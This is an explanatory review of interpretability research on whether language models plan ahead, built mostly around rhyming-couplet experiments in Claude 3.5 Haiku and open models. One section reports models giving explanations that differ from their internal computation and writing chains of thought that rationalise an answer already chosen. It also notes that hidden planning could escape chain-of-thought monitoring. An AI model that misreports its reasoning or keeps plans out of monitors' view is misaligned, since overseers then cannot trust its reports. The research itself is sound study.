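# Planning ahead in language models: the evidence, and why scoring whole answers encourages it

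## What it means for a language model to plan ahead

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent the end of a sentence before writing the beginning. But researchers have found cases where a representation of a later word, such as the rhyme that will end a line of verse, forms inside the model before the line begins and influences the words leading up to it. They call this planning. They have looked for it in couplets, computer code, answers to questions and stories, and their results only partly agree.

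The word carries no claim about intentions. It is a claim about cause and effect among the numbers inside a program.

The usual example of planning is a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a line. A model that improvises chooses each word based on the words before it, and looks for a word that fits and rhymes with "grab it" only when it reaches the end of the line. A model that plans chooses "rabbit" first and writes the rest of the line to lead to it. Both processes can produce the same line, so one has to look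 inside the model to tell which it used.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per vector, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. Both are small open models studied in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026). Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and call the intermediate values at every layer and position the model's activations.

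Each layer has two main kinds of component. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions, only from earlier ones to later ones. After the top layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass.

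Two things carry over from one pass to the next: the chosen token and the activations at earlier positions. The software keeps these activations in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and later tokens cannot alter them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, use this when they save a model's state at the end of a sentence in a story and ask what it contains about events the model has yet to write.

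A model could hold a hidden plan in its stored activations. If a pattern representing "rabbit" forms at the line break after "grab it", every later pass can read that pattern through attention, even though the word itself is not in the text. The planning site is the position where such a representation forms and from which later positions read it.

An old objection to the idea that language models plan ahead is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a system that takes constant time per step can't do principled reasoning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) relays this objection and concedes much of it, but replies that rhyming doesn't need principled reasoning. People also plan their speech ahead, though psychologists have shown that their planning abilities are quite limited, and fairly simple programs were producing passable verse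 years ago. The objection rules out a thorough search through possible sentences, but not a heuristic that needs little computation and settles on a rhyme word early.

### The two stages of training

A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training. In the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of existing text and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This stage produces a base model. Throughout it, the model predicts each token from the real text before it rather than from its own earlier predictions, which is called teacher forcing.

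In the second stage, developers turn the base model into an assistant, here called a post-trained model. They train it partly on example answers, which it learns to predict much as it learned to predict other text. In another part of this stage, the model writes its own answers, and each finished answer receives a single numerical score. The score may come from human raters, from a reward model (a second network trained to imitate the raters), or from an automatic test, such as running code to see if it works. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from text it has just written.

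The distinction matters because several groups suspect that the second stage favours planning. Nainani and colleagues hypothesise that it does so because its objectives concern several steps or a goal, while the base model's objective concerns one token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, base their conjecture on teacher forcing, the first-stage practice of having the model predict each token from the true text rather than from its own output. Suppose a sentence needs "an" before "accountant" and the model would have written "a". In first-stage training the true text supplies "an" anyway, whereas a model trained on its own output has to continue from its mistake.

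### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues divide planning into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a goal token at a later position. In backward planning, it uses those representations to produce the tokens in between. They call planning successful when the representation helps cause the goal token to appear and the tokens in between make the goal token more likely.

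Hanna and Ameisen write causation into the definition from the start. Given a prompt of *n* tokens, a model plans if it has a representation of some token or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, that is, a run of words into which *t* fits.

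Requiring *k* to exceed 1 excludes the trivial case, since every model represents its next token just before writing it. The shortest plan that can qualify reaches one word past the next, as when a model writes "an" because it is planning to write "accountant" afterward. The causal definition is the better one to use, and the experiments of Maar and colleagues also test for causation, so the two papers differ less in practice than in wording.

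A model could plan forward without planning backward. For example, it might represent the sound "-ight" throughout a line of verse and end the line on "night", but choose the same words before "night" as it would have without a target rhyme. A reader might reasonably question whether this counts as planning.

Backward planning is also the harder kind to measure, because a line can license its last word more or less strongly. Almost any line can be forced to end on almost any word. In one measure, Maar and colleagues take the second line of a finished couplet, delete its last word, hide the first line, and have the model fill the gap. For example, the model sees only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that this is verse, and they check whether it still produces "trick" or another word with that rhyme. If the line was written for that rhyme, the model should produce the rhyme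 more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes.

### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler definition that leaves out causation. On this definition, a model plans at a given scale, such as the paragraph, if information about the content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before it writes that content. This is easy to test and needs no theory of the mechanism. But the paper acknowledges that a complex enough decoder may infer, from correlations, a plan that isn't present, and that failure to decode a plan doesn't rule one out.

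Hanna and Ameisen reject the definition itself. Consider a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could probably predict the number five places ahead from the model's present activations, even though the model needs only the last number and the rule "add two" to continue, and does no planning. The same objection applies to any measure of association, including the one in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which estimates how much information a summary of the model's computation on the prompt contains about its states at later tokens.

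Their other example shows that a causal link to the later word may not be enough to count as planning. A model working through "The capital of Texas is Austin" may well form a representation of Austin at the word "Texas". Deleting that representation may prevent "Austin" from appearing, which would satisfy the first condition. But the second condition fails because the representation doesn't influence the word in between. The model would write "is" there whether or not it had represented the capital, so it has looked up the answer early and used it later without planning "is" around it.

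A model doesn't always use the information that a classifier can decode from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen tested for this on a task from earlier work. They gave models the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked them to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained a small classifier to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. The classifier did well on Llama-3 8B, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token, at every layer, with those from a different prompt that had led to a different animal. If the classifier had found the plan, the second animal should have appeared in the first story. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tried, and mostly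 the animal didn't change at all.

This doesn't quite prove that there was no plan. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that some of the relevant information might be at other positions, and Llama-3 8B responded to the swap more than the Qwen models did. But the researchers also found that the sentences were generic. In "A small, curious fox", the words before "fox" don't prepare for it, since many animals are small and curious. So the second condition looks doubtful here too.

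In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) offer a plausible explanation of why a model writing couplets might hold information that it doesn't use. If the attention heads at a line break attend strongly to the rhyme word just before it, information about the rhyme will build up at the line break, whether or not any later computation uses it. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", from which a decoder can read the coming rhyme, from a "causally active planning site", where swapping the activations redirects the rhyme. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, the line break held a planning-compatible representation. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, had a causally active planning site.

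Jung and colleagues add a check that falls between reading a model's activations and intervening on them. A story's next event can often be guessed from the text so far, so a classifier that predicts it from activations may have found only what is already clear from the text. They therefore trained other predictors on the text alone and tested whether the activations gave better predictions. Steering still needs a separate test, because the coming event was about as readable in Google's Gemma as in OLMo, another open model, but pushing on the corresponding direction changed the stories only in OLMo, at least with the settings they tried.

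### The measuring tools

A probe is the small classifier from the experiments above. Researchers collect activations from many texts, label each with the fact of interest, such as the rhyme that eventually came, and train the probe to predict the label. If it succeeds, the information is present at that position in a form the probe can extract, but this doesn't show that the model extracts it too. A flexible probe may also have memorised its labels or picked up quirks of the example texts, so its accuracy means little without a baseline.

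The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the vector at a middle layer as if it were the top layer's output, which gives a ranking of tokens at that layer. Tokens that rank highly there may drop in later layers. Jacopin used this method on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymes unreliably, and found rhyme words that appeared in the middle layers but were gone by the last one.

Steering changes the model's activations instead of reading them. Maar and colleagues collect lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", average the activations at the last word (or at the line break) for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a vector that points from one rhyme to the other. They multiply it by 1.5, add it at a single token while the model is writing, and check whether the next line's rhyme changes. If it does, the activations at that position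 can evidently control a word several tokens later. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the same direction without steering. A large enough vector in any direction will also change something, so careful studies repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same size.

Activation patching makes a more natural substitution because it uses values the model really produced, which are less likely to push it into a state it would never reach. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as first lines with different rhymes, copy the activations at one position and layer from the second run into the first, and let the model continue writing. If the new line takes on the second rhyme, the model is using information at that position. However, the patch also copies everything else at that position and layer, and a null result doesn't show that the information there is unused, because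 the model can also get it through other positions.

The last group of tools splits activations into readable parts. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express the activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Each entry in the list is a feature, and with luck it responds to a single concept, such as the word "rabbit". A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation and rebuilds the same activation from the features. A transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out, and so describes what that layer computes. Written out, with **h** for the input to the MLP:

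**z** = *f*(W_enc **h** + b_enc), and the predicted output is W_dec **z** + b_dec

Here **z** holds the features, the W's and b's are learned, and *f* is a simple function, often one that sets negative values to zero. In the Qwen-3 models (made by Alibaba) that Hanna and Ameisen studied, **z** has 163,840 entries per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then trace which features increase the activation of others on the way to an output word, and draw the result as a circuit.

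Such a circuit describes a stand-in for the model. Lindsey and colleagues treat their circuits as a source of hypotheses to test by suppressing or boosting features in the real model. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it misses any feature that works by changing which tokens the model attends to. If no "rabbit" feature turns up, the model may lack one, or the transcoder may have failed to learn it.

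Whether a study finds planning can depend on the method it uses. Jacopin reports that six methods acting directly on the residual stream, including ordinary steering and patching, failed to redirect a single rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, while steering with transcoder features succeeded. Maar and colleagues used ordinary steering on 23 models, from 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) upwards, and shifted the rhyme in all of them. The studies used different prompts and positions, so their results may conflict less than they seem to, but one group's failure to find planning with one method is weak evidence that the model doesn't plan.

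### A stricter test

Nainani and colleagues combine several of these tools into a test that a single feature either passes or fails. It has two parts. The first, future-token encoding, asks whether the feature stands for a word still to come: put the direction that the feature writes into the residual stream through the logit lens, and the future word must be among the top few tokens. The second, precursor influence, asks whether the feature does anything about it. Subtract a scaled copy of that direction at an early position and have the model write on from there. Three things must then happen:

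- the next token changes;
- at least one of the tokens between it and the future word changes;
- the future word disappears from the output.

If the model planned the second line of the couplet, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break should change the words leading up to the rhyme ("like a starving") as well as the rhyme itself. This happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". If the model improvised, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break should leave the line unchanged, and only suppression just before the final word should matter. A feature that encodes the future word but has no effect until just before that word therefore counts as improvisation under this test.

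Nainani and colleagues mark two kinds of cases "can't say" and leave them out of their counts. In the first, the future word already appears in the prompt, so the feature may be tracking the prompt. In the second, suppressing the feature turns the output to gibberish, so all three changes occur but are weak evidence of planning.

There are too many features to test them all at every token. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token text has some 40 million combinations of feature and token (the paper gives a figure ten times smaller). So the researchers first isolate the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that account for most of the model's prediction of the next token. They then discard those that point to no future word and suppress the rest in clusters of about fifty that point to the same word.

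The test is strict in some ways and lenient in others. It excludes a model that chooses its rhyme early but doesn't adjust the words leading up to it, because the test requires those words to change. It could also miss a plan held in some form other than a word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme like "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the logit lens may not connect either feature with "stayed". The test is lenient about how the words in between change. None of the three requirements checks that the original words suited the future word better than their replacements do, which is what Hanna and Ameisen's "licenses" and the fill-the-gap measure are meant to capture. A feature would therefore pass if removing it just led the model to continue the sentence in a different but still grammatical way.

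### Hidden plans and written ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. A model may list the steps of a proof, or outline an essay and then follow the outline. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. How an explicit plan works is clear because later passes process it like any other text, and a person can read it too. The research on couplets and code concerns implicit planning, and experimenters are careful to exclude explicit plans. For example, Jung and colleagues switched off the thinking modes of the two models that had one.

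A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can't replace an examination of its internal computation, because the two may differ. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But its internal features showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

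Hidden planning may also shape a model's written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which a hint pushes a model towards a wrong answer and the model then writes a chain of thought that argues for that answer. On their reading, the model settled on the answer first and wrote the reasoning to reach it, just as "rabbit" was chosen before the line that leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen regard hidden planning as a safety matter because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought would miss a plan that is never written down. The planning they found in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters was rudimentary, though it grew with model size.

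## How Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found a plan in the carrot couplet after setting out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers. They had guessed that the model improvised, in which case two parallel paths would have led to the last word. One would favour words that make sense after "like a starving", the other would favour words that rhyme with "grab it", and "rabbit" would win because both paths supported it.

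This makes the result slightly more credible, since researchers tend to find the mechanisms they are looking for. But the expectation was informal, and Lindsey and colleagues say they did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

### Tracing a word back to its causes

The method works backwards from one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, and the companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

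The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Putting it in place of the MLPs gives a "replacement model" that only approximates the original. To correct this, for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the MLPs, and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

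From this version, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows the circuit for one output token. They remove the parts that contribute little and group by hand the remaining features that seem to mean the same thing and play the same role. "Rabbit" below refers to one of these groups.

To test the graph, the researchers edit features in Haiku itself. They suppress a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual value, and inject a group by setting its features to a large positive value. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring the effects of these edits.

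### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line about the carrot, and a line break. Haiku output the most likely token at each step.

In the researchers' graph for the word "rabbit", an important group of features was active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected to find the two paths meeting at the end of the line. Features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for particular words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features feed a separate group that raises the probability of writing the token "rabbit". The full graph is more complicated and also includes, for example, features for words containing the "ab" sound of "grab".

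The features for the planned words seem to be the ordinary ones for those words, not a special set for planning. The "green" feature used in later experiments came from another poem, where it had the same role. It responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled.

Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the model is weighing alternatives and not simply predicting its own output. That conclusion seems too strong on this evidence alone, because a prediction can also be split between two outcomes. Changing the features and seeing what Haiku writes gives better evidence.

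### Changing the planned word

The researchers made each edit at the line break and measured its effect in two ways. In one set of experiments, they kept the second line through "His hunger was like a starving" and looked only at how Haiku finished it. In the other, they had Haiku write the whole second line 500 times for each edit and counted how often each last word appeared. The table gives the most common results from Lindsey and colleagues.

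| Edit at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when Haiku writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, then gift, bit and hit at about 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
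| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The middle column shows that Haiku handles rhyme and meaning separately. Without the "it" rhyme, Haiku still names an animal that might be starving, but not one that rhymes. With an "ee" rhyme injected, it names animals that rhyme with the new sound. When Haiku writes the whole line without the "it" rhyme, some of its endings rhyme with "grab" instead ("Now he was full, no need to blabber"), which is consistent with the "ab" features in the graph.

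Suppressing the "it" rhyme also cut the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of normal, as the graph predicted. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an edit, which guarantees some agreement with the graph below that layer. They regard the edit's effects on what Haiku writes as the most important check, because those effects don't have this problem.

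The usual account of the experiment, in which Haiku plans "rabbit" and turns to "habit" when the researchers suppress that word, describes what happens when Haiku takes the most likely token at each step. In the right-hand column, where the researchers sampled whole lines, only 22% ended in "rabbit" before any suppression, and suppressing it didn't make "habit" more common. Many lines ended in "it" instead, as in "The rabbit knew he really craved it", and these remained common even after the researchers suppressed both planned words. So a good share of Haiku's lines for this couplet must come about in some way other than planning "rabbit" or "habit".

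The edits are also very strong, with most suppressions in the table using a multiplier of −10. Setting the "rabbit" features to zero would show what Haiku does without them, but setting them to minus ten times their usual value also steers Haiku away from the word. So, as with other steering, the experiments don't show how much Haiku relies on these features in an ordinary run.

To test whether the location mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, then measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The edit worked only at the line break. This is hard to explain as improvisation, but it fits the graph, where the features for the planned word are active only at the line break and a different group of features produces the word later. But Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often this result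 holds across poems, and later found that the line break had no such effect in two small open models.

### The words leading up to the rhyme

The evidence so far mostly concerns the last word, so it supports forward planning. To check for backward planning, the researchers built a second graph for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break appeared in it. These features activate others for a comparison that ends in a noun, which make "like" more probable. This fits what happened when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break. Haiku continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit", dropping the comparison, which wouldn't have suited the new ending.

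The "green" experiments test this more broadly. "Green" is an awkward ending for a line that starts "His hunger was like a starving", yet at least 41% of completions ended in it, some only by adding another noun first ("gremlin green"). When Haiku could write the whole line, 73% ended in "green", although the researchers injected the word at a third of the strength. Haiku wrote lines in which "green" made sense, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". If the edit had affected only the choice of the last word, there would be no reason to expect it to work better when Haiku could also choose the earlier words.

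These lines don't rhyme with "grab it". Haiku wrote towards the word the researchers had injected even though this broke the rhyme, which suggests that it doesn't reliably check the planned word against the first line and correct it as it writes the rest of the line.

### The same edit in other poems

Lindsey and colleagues then randomly sampled 25 poems and injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into them. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, this presumably means 35 successes in 50 trials, with each word tested once on each poem.

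Given the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku on its own wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" as the second. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results were less graceful, such as the line "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

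When the researchers injected "rabbit" into a poem about rain, Haiku wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which they list as a success even though it doesn't contain the injected word. This may mean that the features represent the idea of a rabbit more than the word itself. It also makes it somewhat unclear what the researchers counted towards the 70%.

The success rate measures how often a strong edit at the line break could make Haiku use a given word. It doesn't measure how often Haiku plans a rhyme without such an edit. The closest evidence for that is that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned or the transcoder may have missed the plan, so half is not a reliable estimate of how often Haiku plans.

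### How far the case can be generalised

Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the specific examples they studied. They suspect that planning in poems is more widespread, but don't claim that it is. They chose the examples because their method had turned up something interesting in them, and they call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". Anthropic's summary for general readers makes a broader claim, that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

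The method limits what even successful examples can show. Each graph explains a single token, and the researchers have not made the method work on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. All the graphs in the paper, including those for the couplet, rely on a transcoder that may reproduce the MLPs' outputs through a different mechanism. Uninterpretable error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs that the paper highlights. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attends to the line break from the end of the second line. This omits a large part of the mechanism, since the plan forms at one position and takes effect at another.

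The edits to Haiku avoid several of these problems because they change the real model and the researchers can see the result in its output. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them. Maar and colleagues describe the evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. They say they used simpler methods to test for planning in open models because training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest-sized model.

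This case also doesn't show where the planning came from. Haiku is a finished assistant, and the researchers did not run the same experiments on its base model. The paper lists how planning emerges during training among its open questions. For another behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues argue that the second stage of training created a general "harmful request" feature, because that feature is active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant, the format of the second-stage data. The features for planned words, by contrast, respond to words like "green" in ordinary text, so the first stage could well have produced them. But the planning also depends on the connections that activate these features at the line break and use them to shape the next line, and those could have come from either stage.

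## Testing rhyme planning in open models

Researchers can download an open model, change its activations and see what it writes. Five groups have looked for rhyme planning in such models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call planning a "universal mechanism" and report it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in a model with 14 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to a small model, which wrote a good second line without planning it.

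Much of the conflict disappears if we separate keeping track of a rhyme sound from planning a line around it. A model has to keep track of the sound at the end of the first line to rhyme at all. To plan the way Haiku did, it also has to choose the earlier words of the second line to suit that line's ending. The five studies give strong evidence that open models keep track of the sound, but much weaker evidence that they choose the earlier words to suit the ending.

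### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Maar and colleagues ran the largest experiment, on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. They chose ten rhyme families, or sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, first normally and then with the vector for a different rhyme added at a single token.

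The models wrote the new rhyme about as often as they had written the correct one without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. These are best-case results because the researchers used whichever layer and position worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. But for the most capable models, a few example lines, and sometimes a single pair, were enough to compute a vector that worked.

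Hanna and Ameisen edited transcoder features instead, in five Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had each smaller model write the second lines. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel, like "craze" and "page". At the end of the first line, they then multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and raised those for a different rhyme to seven times their original strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

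That 40% isn't strictly comparable with the 60%, because the researchers edited only couplets that the model had already rhymed. The 40% may also understate the effect of a complete edit, since the automatic search for rhyme features misses a fair number of them, according to Hanna and Ameisen.

Both groups count these results as forward planning, since an edit at the end of one line determines a word at the end of the next. This seems too generous when the only edit is to the last word of the first line, since a model that improvises would respond the same way. Such a model looks back at the first line for a sound to match only when it reaches the end of the second. If the activations at "brick" are changed to resemble those at "pain", it will find a different sound and write a different rhyme. The edit has much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt.

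Maar and colleagues could steer all 23 models at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, where this worry applies most. They did rule out a cruder version of it, in which all the words in a rhyme family end in the same token and the vector swaps that token for another. Most of their rhyming words are single tokens, so they don't share a final token. But the vector could still be swapping one sound for another, with the model looking up the sound only when it needs it.

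An experiment by Ma and Rui helps separate these possibilities. They wrote five pairs of first lines that end in different words with similar meanings, such as "filled with silent doom" and "filled with silent dread". They patched activations from the "dread" line into the "doom" line and counted how often the model then rhymed with "dread". The table gives the percentages when they patched every layer at once, either at the last word or at the line break. Each percentage comes from 100 couplets.

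| Model | Last word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

The lines in each pair are identical except for the last word, so copying every layer at that word is nearly the same as giving the model the other line. The middle column therefore mostly shows how well each model rhymes. The right-hand column is more informative because the line break contains no word to rhyme with. If an edit there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and be using it from there.

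### The line break as a planning site

In Haiku, the features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, so Ma and Rui first checked whether other models' activations there contained information about the rhyme. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict a model's eventual rhyme word from its activations at the line break, and tested them on 200 more. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe at the first token of the second line. If information about the rhyme simply built up as the text went on, probes at the later position should do at least as well.

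It was worse, and the gap in accuracy grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, Ma and Rui couldn't distinguish it from zero in models up to 8 billion parameters, but it was clear in the largest model of each family. On ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, even though the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average.

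The line break in a couplet is special, but not necessarily because the model has already chosen a rhyme word there. A probe can often predict "night" correctly from the sound of "fright" alone.

As the table shows, though, only Gemma 3 27B uses the information at the line break. Copying activations one layer at a time showed that the last word controls the rhyme in the early layers of this 62-layer model. Around layer 30, the last word's influence drops sharply and the line break's rises, peaking at layer 33, where copying its activations changed the rhyme in 63% of couplets. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the line break had almost no influence at any layer, even though the probes could detect the rhyme there.

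Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them. But Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering vectors for ten rhymes and much more data. Steering at the line break then produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B, and had no measurable effect in the other two models. I trust the contrast between the models more than any single rate.

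Maar and colleagues found a similar contrast. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so the Gemma 2 9B result doesn't contradict theirs. In that model, Maar and colleagues also found a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the line break after a first line ending in such a word. The feature stays inactive at the line break after the second line, when the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break, which is consistent with the lack of a pronounced steering effect at the line break in that model.

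### The attention heads that carry the rhyme

If information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break, attention heads must move it. Ma and Rui looked for these heads in Gemma 3 27B. First they ran the original line with only the last word's activations replaced, and recorded what each head wrote at the line break. Then they ran the original line unchanged and inserted the recorded outputs of a few chosen heads at the line break. Inserting the outputs of five heads from layers 28 and 30 switched 57% of the couplets to the other rhyme, 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

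Three of the five heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word of the first line. They appear to copy its sound to the line break and store it there for later use. This involves less planning than choosing a word such as "rabbit" at that point.

Maar and colleagues studied the next stage in Gemma 2 9B, when the model uses the rhyme to write the second line. One of their first lines was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Partway through the second line, the model was more likely to continue with "every trick" than "sun and rain", but steering it towards "-ain" at the line break reversed this. To find out which attention heads were responsible, they removed the steering and replaced the outputs of just two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with those heads' outputs from the steered run.

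They measured the effect by the difference between the model's scores for the first token of each continuation. A negative difference means that the model prefers its original continuation:

- without steering: −2.6
- with steering: 5.48
- with only the two heads changed: 4.61

Changing the two heads thus moved the difference by 7.21, which is 89% of the 8.08 that steering moved it. In three other couplets, the figures were 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% couplet, the difference stayed below zero, so the model was still more likely to produce its original continuation. Four couplets are enough to show that these heads matter, but not that they account for most of steering's effect in general.

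The two heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. But they significantly affect the next token only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. Later MLP layers turn the sound information the heads pass on into particular words.

Maar and colleagues also blocked attention to the last word and the line break in Gemma 3 27B. The model rhymed badly when they blocked both, but still rhymed well when they blocked either one alone. This is a little surprising if the line break takes over from the last word at layer 30, as Ma and Rui found. The model may normally get the rhyme from the line break but be able to use the last word when the line break is blocked.

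### What Jacopin replicated

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result more directly, using cross-layer transcoders on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when he gave it a single line, but did so 78% of the time after an example couplet. He therefore used four-line poems that stop just before the last word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for words like "out" and injected the feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word rose to 46% when he did this at the last position, but stayed near 5 in 100 million at every other position.

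The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site. Jacopin's July 2026 revision withdraws part of that claim. In these models, the edit works at the final token of the prompt, and editing the line break does nothing. This replicates only the finding that the edit works at a single position.

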